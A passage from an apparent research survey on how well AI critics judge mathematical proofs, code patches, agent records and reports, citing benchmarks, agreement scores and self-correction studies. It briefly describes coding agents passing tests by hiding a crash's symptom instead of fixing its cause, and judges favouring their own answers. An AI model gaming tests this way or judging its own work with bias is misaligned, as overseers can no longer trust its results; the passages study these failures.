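Here O<sub>ij</sub> is the number of solutions that one grader gives i points and the other gives j, and E<sub>ij</sub> is the number expected if the two graders' marks were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the formula squares the differences, one disagreement of four points counts as much as sixteen disagreements of one point.

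Two human experts had a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and differed by at most one point on 85%. The table gives the average kappa of individual attempts by several models, first with a reference solution and marking scheme, and then with only the problem and the solution to be graded.

| Grader | With reference and scheme | Without |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (reasoning on) | 0.63 | 0.40 |
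| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Even with the extra material, no model reached 0.70, which Ospanov and colleagues take as the minimum for automated scoring. Without it, the best result was 0.53, obtained by combining 16 grades from one model. Grading without the material is closer to how people use critics, since someone who has a reference solution seldom needs a new proof.

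The reference did not help every model. Ospanov and colleagues found that some smaller models could not follow it and made up content that it did not contain. The reference also changed the direction of the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about half a point too few on average without it, and over one point too many with it. One possible reason for the higher scores is that the flawed solutions were edited copies of the reference, so nearly identical to it that a model comparing the two would overlook the planted error. If so, the results with a reference may understate how well models grade proofs that take a different approach.

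Ospanov and colleagues also had models write arguments for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair each argument was, making more calls for the most promising grades. This method raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's to 0.57, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it did no better than a majority vote with a good prompt. The method also needs a reference solution.

### A stricter critic loses good proofs

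Newer critics show the same trade-off between the two kinds of error. The Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026, invited the public to prove formulas for mathematical constants with the help of AI. It received 228 submissions containing 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built to help judge the submissions. The pipeline runs the code, has a model summarise the proof and the code separately and list the problems in each, and compares the two summaries. The critic then uses all this material to reach its verdict.

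The pipeline was tested on 137 submissions with Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna as critics. Human reviewers had judged 54 of the proofs correct, 30 partly correct and 53 seriously flawed. Across the three critics, false acceptances of written proofs fell from 7.1% to 4.9% of all verdicts, but the share of correct proofs that the critics marked down rose from 28.4% to 35.8%. Overall agreement with the reviewers fell from 66.2% to 63.3%.

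The pipeline lowered the FPR from about 12% to 8% and the TPR from 72% to 64%, which amounts to nine fewer false acceptances and twelve more false rejections over 411 verdicts. It also raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 80% to 84%. It would therefore suit someone who needs one correct proof from many candidates, but not a contest organiser who must mark every entrant fairly.

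The pipeline helped more clearly with the accompanying code, where agreement rose from 54.2% to 63.3% and false acceptances fell by half. The human verdicts are a weaker standard than those in *Hard2Verify*, because usually only one reviewer judged each part of a submission, and the reviewers had read AI summaries and used an AI assistant.

### Open problems

Critics have their greatest potential value on problems that nobody has solved, where experts' time is scarce. Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős listed 700 as open in December 2025. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all of them. Aletheia writes a solution, checks it with a critic that works in ordinary language, and revises it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that 212 solutions passed this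 critic. Mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of these:

- 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed;
- 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, and only 13 of these (6.5% of the 200) answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask.

More than two thirds of the solutions that passed the critic were therefore unsound. The critic still saved the mathematicians from grading 488 other answers. Its error rates are unknown, because nobody reports grading the answers it rejected. If seven of those were technically correct, for example, the critic would have had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 22%. Those rates would be respectable on a balanced test, but the success formula shows that they are not enough when correct answers are this rare.

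The other 50 technically correct solutions did not answer the intended question. Most relied on a reading of the problem that made it easy, often because Aletheia had not received the website's definitions of technical terms. A critic that checks whether each step follows would rightly approve such a proof. Of the 13 solutions that did answer the intended question, 8 were to problems already solved in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) therefore warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proving open problems.

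A newer system had much better results with a stricter critic. *QED* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that tried to prove results in 18 research projects. GPT-5.5 judged 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, and experts in each field upheld all 17. It passed 8% of the candidates, while Aletheia's critic had passed 30%. Strictness may not be the only reason for the better results, because the model was also newer and the researchers could ask collaborating experts about the problems. With only 17 accepted proofs, the share of the critic's acceptances that are wrong could still be as high as one in six. The experts' verdicts on the accepted proofs also don't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

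Research proofs are hard to judge because a false claim can look like common knowledge. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three First Proof questions. Each made at least one essential claim without justifying it. In one proof, the model presented a false statement as a "fundamental result" of the field and reasoned correctly from it to the wrong answer.

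A tool that searched for such phrases and asked a model about them caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. It missed cases where the proof applied a real theorem whose conditions were not met. A critic has to know the theorem's conditions and check them against the case to catch this error. Eight proofs by a mid-range model cannot show how common the problem is in proofs by stronger models.

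### Formal checking against a critic's opinion

In Lean, an author can't simply cite an unsupported "fundamental result" to justify a step. The author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from definitions, axioms and results already proved. Acceptance doesn't depend on who wrote the argument or how confident or polished it sounds. An author can assume a claim without proving it, but only through explicit commands that a program can search for. In the Ramanujan Challenge, the reviewers judged none of the submissions that used such commands to have correct code.

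Several AI proofs from 2026 have been checked this way. Sorani and colleagues cite OpenAI's September proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. That proof came with a Lean formalization. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that in January GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, put the proofs into Lean. One of the Ramanujan Challenge's two open conjectures also received a complete Lean proof.

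*FrontierMath Erdős*, a 2026 benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, gave five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems and counted only solutions accepted by Lean, a formal proof checker. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other systems solved none. That is far fewer than the 212 answers that passed Aletheia's critic, but because Lean checked the two proofs, nobody has to search them for a bad step.

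People still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem they meant. Four entrants submitted Lean code for the Ramanujan conjecture just mentioned, and two of the submissions did not state the conjecture at all. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that when Aristotle proved that problem in Lean, the website's wording was vague and the intended meaning unclear. Feng and colleagues found that even Erdős's own paper could misstate a problem. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as printed there, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had intended a different question.

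Reading a statement and its definitions takes far less time than reading a proof, so checking only those still saves a lot of time. A critic could help by comparing the formal statement with the original natural-language statement, but its verdict would again be an opinion. Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. Erdős problem 397, which both Aletheia and GPT-5.2 Pro solved, turned out to be almost the same as a question from China's 2012 olympiad team selection test.

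The main obstacle to using Lean everywhere is translating proofs into it. Its libraries cover only a small part of research mathematics, and *Pseudo-Formalization* notes that formalizing a research result can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance. Mathematicians therefore still check some important proofs by reading them. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, nine mathematicians published their own verification the same day, as *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes. In the Ramanujan Challenge, the first correct solutions to three of the eight main questions had no Lean version, so the organisers had to read the written proofs to judge them.

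## How well do critics judge code, agents' work and written reports?

A critic of a proof has only the argument to examine. For a program, it can also use the results of running the code, and a wrong output is enough to reject the program even if nobody has found the faulty line. An agent leaves a long record of its commands and their results, which contains much of the evidence a critic needs, though that evidence can be hard to find. A research report makes many separate claims, which a critic can check one by one.

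### One criterion at a time

RuVerBench tests only how well a model can judge whether a piece of work meets one stated requirement. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built it from 1,615 cases about AI-written research reports and 843 about the records of coding agents. The reports average 7,100 tokens and the records 49,400. Two groups of annotators labelled every case separately and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

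The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, for some of the 18 models tested. Guessing scores 50%.

| Critic | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.3% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

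The best critics did about as well as the annotators, even though the comparison favours the annotators because their answers became the final labels wherever the two groups agreed. The criteria were unusually clear, because Peng and colleagues had removed any that were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to check from the evidence supplied.

Small error rates compound over many criteria. If a critic judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it would judge all 20 criteria for a report correctly only 36% of the time.

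A common error was accepting work that met only part of a criterion. In a simplified example from the paper, a user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant's hidden instructions forbid revealing secrets or mentioning that rule. It refuses, but says it has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion is that the assistant should not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions, and the critic marks it as met because the key stayed secret. Critics also made the opposite error of adding requirements that were not in the criterion. On coding records, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more likely to overlook a missing step.

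Peng and colleagues tried several ways of running six models as critics on a fifth of the cases. Checking several criteria in one call saves money because the critic reads the long record only once. This changed accuracy little on research reports, but on coding records every model became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments by the same model helped, especially on coding records, but almost all of the gain came within the first three to five votes. A prompt that required criteria to be met explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

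These scores show that a good critic can tell whether a written report contains what someone asked for, but not that it can find every false claim. People wrote the criteria in advance, so the critic did not have to decide which claims to check, and a report could meet every criterion and still cite a source that does not exist.

### Judging code by reading it

Critics have improved quickly at judging code. GPT-4o barely beat guessing on *JudgeBench* in 2024. By July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect on that benchmark's coding problems, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues found in *CodeJudgeBench* (2025). They therefore built a harder test of 5,352 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to a task based on a programming contest problem. The answers were programs, repairs to faulty programs, or single test cases, and the critics could not run code.

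Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 82.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 79.9%. Models that did not reason at length before answering scored below 60%, including several trained specifically as judges. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 65.6%, while a 70-billion-parameter judge scored 56.4%. On the hardest pairs of programs, even Gemini's accuracy fell to 62.2%, partly because Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many leading critics had misjudged a pair.

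Accuracy on pairs also overstates how well a critic picks from a larger set. In another test, each problem had five programs, and a critic succeeded only if it preferred a correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 81.9% of the time with programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42.5% of the time with its own. The best of the other critics reached only 44.3% on Gemini's programs, so the main reason for the gap is probably that Gemini's mistakes were harder to spot or came on harder problems.

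Asking for separate scores from 1 to 5 worked poorly because about half of the pairs tied. Critics usually did slightly better when they saw the generator's whole reply instead of the code alone. The reply's explanation may help a critic follow the program, but it also lets the generator influence the verdict without improving the code.

### Too lenient or too strict

When a critic has to accept or reject a single item, its verdict depends heavily on how strict it is. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), led from the National University of Singapore, found critics that accepted nearly everything. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on the mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs, which high-school students had written for 69 assignments. The same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Experts had marked all the comments from six of the models, about 6,000 in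 total.

Most critics accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so this weakness had little effect on overall accuracy. A critic that accepted 96% of valid comments and rejected 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepted everything. Filtering with it would raise the share of valid comments only from 92.5% to 94%.

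Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid comments, the highest share of any critic, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share. By the same calculation, filtering with it would raise the valid share to 95.7% but discard about one valid comment in six. A majority vote of all 14 critics rejected only 19.2% of invalid comments. Rejecting a comment when at least four critics rejected it raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid ones, but Jain and colleagues needed expert labels to find that four was the best number.

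Other critics have done even worse at telling good work from bad. One AI code reviewer in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) accepted 95.6% of the patches (proposed code changes) that passed their tests and all 26 that failed them.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite problem, that models can reject many correct programs. They tested five models on more than 700 simple programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and had the models judge whether each program met the task's description. On the MBPP tasks, GPT-4o accepted only 3.7% of the faulty programs but rejected 35.9% of the correct ones. It rejected 74.1% of the correct programs when it also had to explain its verdict, and 87.9% when it had to both explain its verdict and provide a corrected program.

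The prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation could not have affected it. The request for an explanation or a fix alone seems to have made GPT-4o look for faults. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP programs with the shortest prompt and 62.3% with the longest. Nearly half of the 4,190 explanations for false rejections claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task description. Some of the MBPP rejections may be due to vague task descriptions, which are often only a sentence long.

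Both studies used GPT-4o as a critic. When judging comments on students' programs, every critic had a TPR of at least 83.8%, so GPT-4o rejected at most 16.2% of the valid comments. It rejected between 36% and 88% of the correct MBPP programs. Its strictness therefore depended on the task and the prompt, so developers cannot assume that a critic will be as strict on a new task as it was on an old one.

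On MBPP with the shortest prompt, GPT-4o accepted correct programs at 17 times the rate it accepted incorrect ones. That would make it an excellent filter for a large batch of such programs, but not for single attempts, where Iyengar's critic also rejected correct solutions.

### What running the code adds

A critic that reads only a patch is not shown the code that the agent should have changed but didn't. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix issues in Python projects. Of these, 101 failed the official tests, most often because the patch left out something necessary.

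In one case, an agent had to make Django, a web framework, reject values other than true and false for a setting. The agent added a check that the value was in (True, False) and wrote a test for it. Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the new code still accepted 1. The patch looked reasonable, but the official test exposed the error.

On a development set with nine such omissions, Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine patches when it saw only the changed code. Adding organised but unchecked notes on what might be missing made critics reject good and bad patches alike. On 122 other attempts, GPT-4.1 with these notes rejected 69% of the defective patches and 62% of the acceptable ones. With the official test results, GPT-4.1 made no errors, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 98% of the defective patches and none of the acceptable ones. Those results in effect gave the critics the answer, because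 the same tests defined which patches counted as correct, yet Qwen-2.5-72B still rejected 47% of the acceptable patches.

In practice there are no official tests, so someone has to write them. Guo and colleagues had a model write a test for each issue and kept it only if it failed on the original code, which shows that the test detects some missing behaviour. They then ran it on the patched code. Only 30% of the patches that passed were correct, about the same as the share of acceptable patches among all those that changed any code, so passing was almost no evidence that a patch was correct. Of the patches that failed, 82% were defective, compared with about 70% of all patches that changed any code. These results come from only about twenty patches, because most attempts did not get a usable test.

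Llama-3.1-8B judged the attempts that the automatic checks could not settle. The whole system rejected 76% of the defective patches and 66% of the acceptable ones, and nearly all of the false rejections came from Llama. A stronger critic might have done better.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) measured AI-written tests on a much larger set, 82,579 patches. The tests that caught the most wrong patches rejected 88.6% of them but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. If half of an agent's patches are correct, 81% of those that pass these tests will be correct.

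Critics can also run the code they review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole code base and let it execute code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. GPT-5 received both kinds of access together, so this comparison does not show how much running the code helped on its own.

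### Errors that tests miss

Passing the tests shows only that the code handles the cases they cover. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django issue that required changes to two functions. `escape()` converts special characters into a safe form, and `urlize()` takes text in that form as input. An agent changed the output format of `escape()` but didn't update `urlize()` to handle it. The patch passed every test because none of them covered the two functions together. A critic could have caught the mistake without running anything, by checking where the program uses the output of `escape()`.

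When a test only repeats the original crash, an agent can pass it by hiding the symptom and leaving the cause in place. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which tested fixes to the Linux kernel, describes patches that return early to avoid the crash or replace a bad value with a valid one. In the same work, a model judge agreed about 90% of the time with earlier manual comparisons between agents' patches and developers' fixes for 79 bugs. A patch can also fix the fault but break a project's engineering rules. Every task in *SWE-Gate* (2026) includes a separate test for such a rule.

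How often tests accept wrong code depends on the kind of task. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 repairs to contest programs. All of the repairs passed their tests but differed from the reference solution, and only four were wrong. The paper suggests that the rate was low because each repair started from a nearly correct program. It also cites a false-positive rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 programs from LiveCodeBench, the source of the tests that *CodeJudgeBench* uses as ground truth. For larger projects, engineers who revised a benchmark for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) set aside 73 tasks with faulty tests or test environments, 32 of them because the tests were insufficient.

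Tests can also reject correct code by checking for details that the task never stated. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used two judges to flag tasks with such tests. On the tasks they flagged, 90% of the failing patches broke none of the project's existing tests and failed only the new tests for the issue, compared with 51% on tasks that neither judge flagged. This difference is consistent with overly strict tests, but the new tests could also have caught real mistakes.

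These faults also distort measurements of critics. A critic that rejects the `escape()` patch for the right reason counts as wrong if correctness means passing the tests.

### Learning from the code that people keep

A benchmark records whether an agent's code passed the tests, but in ordinary work someone also has to decide whether to keep it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a 4-billion-parameter critic on about 150,000 stretches of real work with coding agents. Each ran from a user's request to the agent's announcement that it had finished. Their main measure of success was code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final version of the change:

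$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{agent's lines in the final version}}{\text{all lines the agent added or changed}}$$

Only about 4% of the stretches had this label. To learn from the rest, the critic also predicted 24 features that another model, o3, had marked in the records, such as whether the agent had tested too little or the user had asked for a correction.

A critic trained only on benchmark tasks predicted survival slightly worse than guessing. It scored a successful stretch higher than an unsuccessful one 45% of the time, compared with 69% for the critic trained on real work.

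Training on real outcomes also improved critics' choices on a benchmark. Wang and colleagues used 148 SWE-bench issues, each with eight attempts that included both successes and failures. Choosing an attempt at random solved 57.9% of the issues, while the benchmark-trained critic's choices solved 45.6%. The choices of a critic trained on survival alone solved 63.6%, and those of a critic that also predicted the features solved 73.8%. Accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5 did about as well and needed 1.35 attempts on average.

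The critic's gain of 15.9 points over random choice probably overstates how well it recognises correct work. Four of the eight attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. The critic gained only 3.9 points when choosing among four attempts from Sonnet alone, and 2.6 points with four from Opus alone. Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from telling the two models' attempts apart.

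Whether an agent's code survives is some evidence of whether the work was useful to someone, which a benchmark's tests were not designed to measure. But survival is a poor substitute for correctness, because people may keep faulty code that nobody checked or delete good code when plans change. Wang and colleagues use survival to train critics, not as ground truth.

### Code review in use

OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI critics to comment on their own engineers' pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a person usually reviews before they become part of a program. Both companies report how their engineers responded. Trębacz and colleagues also had people evaluate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Comments from GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained for code review, were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant than comments from GPT-5 when GPT-5 was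 shown only the changed lines.

Trębacz and colleagues report that authors at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests by people. When the reviewer had less time to reason, the share of known problems it found also fell more for Codex's code than for human code. Codex and the reviewer used the same underlying model, but these figures do not show whether that caused the difference.

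Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which several agents look for bugs and then check one another's findings to remove false alarms. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The system found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, 7.5 on average, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. A review costs $15 to $25 on average and takes about 20 minutes. In one case the system warned that a one-line change would break a service's login system, and the engineer later said they would not have noticed the problem.

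The 52.7% and under-1% figures measure different things. An engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it as incorrect, so the true share of wrong findings at Anthropic may be well above 1%. At OpenAI, developers may have ignored some correct comments about minor problems and changed code in response to some wrong ones. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a system at the manufacturer Beko where 73.8% of automated comments were resolved, but notes that closing a comment does not show that anyone fixed the fault.

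In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers said that AI review comments were incomplete at least half the time. About a third said that wrong comments could result from the AI lacking project knowledge that nobody had written down.

OpenAI deliberately tuned its reviewer to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the time that a correct comment saves against the time needed to check any comment and the extra cost of a false one. Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment with probability P of being right is then worth making if

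$$30P - 5 - 5(1-P) > 0$$

which requires P to be above 29%. If the bug would cost only 10 minutes, the comment has to be right at least two thirds of the time. A critic used to train a code generator can afford more false alarms, because no engineer has to read them, so Trębacz and colleagues advise against using the same critic for both jobs.

Neither company reports how many bugs its reviewer missed in everyday use. Counting them would require someone to find them by other means. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

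## Does it help that the critic is a different model from the solver?

OpenAI's code reviewer runs on the same underlying model as the coding agent whose work it often checks. If that model misread a requirement while writing the code, it may misread it again during the review. A designer has three options, and each can fix different problems:

- The generator can review its answer in the same conversation. This gives it another chance to notice slips, but its earlier reasoning is still in the prompt and can lead it to the same conclusion again.
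- A second copy of the model can review the answer in a fresh context that contains only the problem and the answer. This removes the influence of the earlier reasoning, but it cannot fill gaps in what the model learned in training.
- A different model can review the answer. It may have learned what the generator did not, but it may also be a weaker critic or have learned the same mistakes.

### Early attempts at self-correction

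Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had each model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again, all in the same conversation. On a sample of 200 grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

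Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure, but Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never had a chance to replace a correct answer. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA with this help. A model without the answer key has to recognise which answers to keep. GPT-4 made so few errors on the mathematics problems that replacing 1% of its correct answers with wrong ones would cancel the benefit of fixing a fifth of its errors.

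Another reported gain from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. On a constrained writing task, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1% with the original prompts. When the first prompt contained the full instructions, the first attempt scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, sent each of GPT-4's answers to GPT-4 in a separate query, which makes the critic a second copy in a fresh context. If the critic rejected an answer, GPT-4 tried again with the critique in view, for up to 15 rounds. They used 100 problems from each of four puzzles:

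- the Game of 24, which asks for a formula that combines four numbers to make 24;
- graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours;
- Blocksworld, where a plan must rearrange stacks of blocks;
- a version of Blocksworld with disguised names.

They also replaced the critic with a program that checks answers perfectly. In the last column of the table, GPT-4 got no feedback and answered the same prompt up to 15 times, stopping when the program accepted an answer.

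| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Program as critic, naming the first error | Program as critic, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 accepted 4% of correct colourings and 7% of wrong ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that a colouring was correct. On Blocksworld, the one puzzle where self-critique helped, it accepted 85% of correct plans and 19% of wrong ones. These results are consistent with a model being able to improve its own answers if its verdicts are accurate enough, although the paper became known as a negative result.

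### Better instructions and reasoning models

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) returned to Blocksworld with models from October 2024. The prompt gave the critic the rules and told it to check each action in turn against them and write down the resulting arrangement of blocks. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the critic took a majority vote of five verdicts. A perfect checker would have raised it to 91.5%.

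The detailed instructions accounted for nearly all of the gain. On a related set of problems with up to seven blocks, self-critique with the full prompt raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. When the prompt only asked the model to verify the plan step by step, accuracy reached 57.5%. Planning puzzles suit this method because their rules are explicit and a critic can follow them mechanically. The method also needs a capable model, since Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on Blocksworld did not improve.

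Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, already do much of this checking while they solve. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check". Such phrases appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1% to 2% by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. When the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models judged their own finished answers, the extra check added almost nothing.

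Two other benchmarks gave similar results. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found only marginal gains from adding self-correction to reasoning models. In *RefineBench* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 revised its answers over several turns without guidance. It had trouble keeping correct answers, and it checked its work much less after the first turn. These results come from open models released in 2025 or earlier, so they may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

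A same-model critic can still be useful for choosing among several attempts. In the experiments with *V1*, Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed more bugs by comparing its own attempts and picking one. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) also found that models usually selected a correct answer from several candidates more often than they produced one in a single attempt.

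Training can also make a model a better critic of its own work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models to check their own solutions, and they became much more accurate at judging another model's solutions too. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems and another to predict a program's output. Using the second copy as the critic worked better than training a single model for both jobs. A separately trained critic can therefore help even if it starts from the same model as the solver.

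### A direct comparison

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared all three options on the same material. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and planted five errors in each. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

| Reviewer | F1 |
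|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second review in the same conversation | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh context | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% |

Only the second review in the same conversation differed significantly from the review in a fresh context. Using a fresh context made little difference to accuracy, and using a small model from another company may have reduced it. Results also differed greatly between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. On code, Opus in a fresh context scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 (40.7% against 37.2%), but on tutorials GPT-5.4 scored much higher (42.1% against 24.5%).

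Different models found different errors. Two fresh reviews by Opus shared 52% of their findings on average, compared with 46% for a review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4, and 37% for one by Opus and one by Gemini 2.5 Flash. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two by Opus found 64.

Much of the apparent benefit of using a different model may have come from using a better one. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two Opus reviews together. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and one review from each model found 82, a difference that could be chance. The counts are also rough, because a program matched findings to errors without a human check, and three sets of Opus reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors.

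A different model can also introduce its own false alarms. About 7% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to be claims that a tool or feature Opus used did not exist.

### Do models favour their own answers?

Models often give their own answers higher scores than they give to other models' answers. This is called self-preference. It may be a bias, or the answers may really be better, so a plain comparison of scores cannot settle the matter. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures it against an independent estimate of quality:

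$$\text{self-preference} = \text{judge's score for its own answer} - \text{independent score for that answer}$$

A fair test of whether a judge favors its own answers has to compare how it scores them with how it scores other models' answers of the same quality. If a judge gives its own answer 9 and the independent score is 7, it may be favoring itself, or it may score every answer two points too high.

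Two papers find that part of judges' apparent bias toward their own answers has other causes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that much of the preference went to answers that were better. A harmful preference remained on problems that the judge solved badly, though longer reasoning reduced it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge may approve its own wrong answer because it cannot do the problem, and so might approve another model's wrong answer just as readily. When they compared the two cases, only 51% of the examples from earlier work were still statistically significant.

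The correction removed many weak examples but little of the overall effect, because the surviving examples accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues measured.

A test on medical answers also suggests that the bias is real. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges ranked it. The size of the effect depended on the measure. By one measure, a judge called Terra was the harshest on its own answers, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Qwen 3.5 122B was generous to its own answers, but they were weak enough that it ranked them above competing answers only 30.2% of the time. The test compared judges with each other rather than with ground truth, so it cannot show whose ranking was right.

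A judge can favour its own work without recognising it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) looked at perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Judges favoured text with low perplexity more than people did, whether or not the judges had written it. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, which could explain why judges favour their own work. If so, judges should also favour text from models that write similarly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that found that judges favoured models from their own family even when following a rubric.

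The harm this does depends on which models wrote the candidates. If one model wrote all eight, a constant bonus for its style would not change their ranking, but more of them, right and wrong, would pass a fixed threshold. If several models wrote them, the bonus could change which one ranks first.

### When models make the same mistakes

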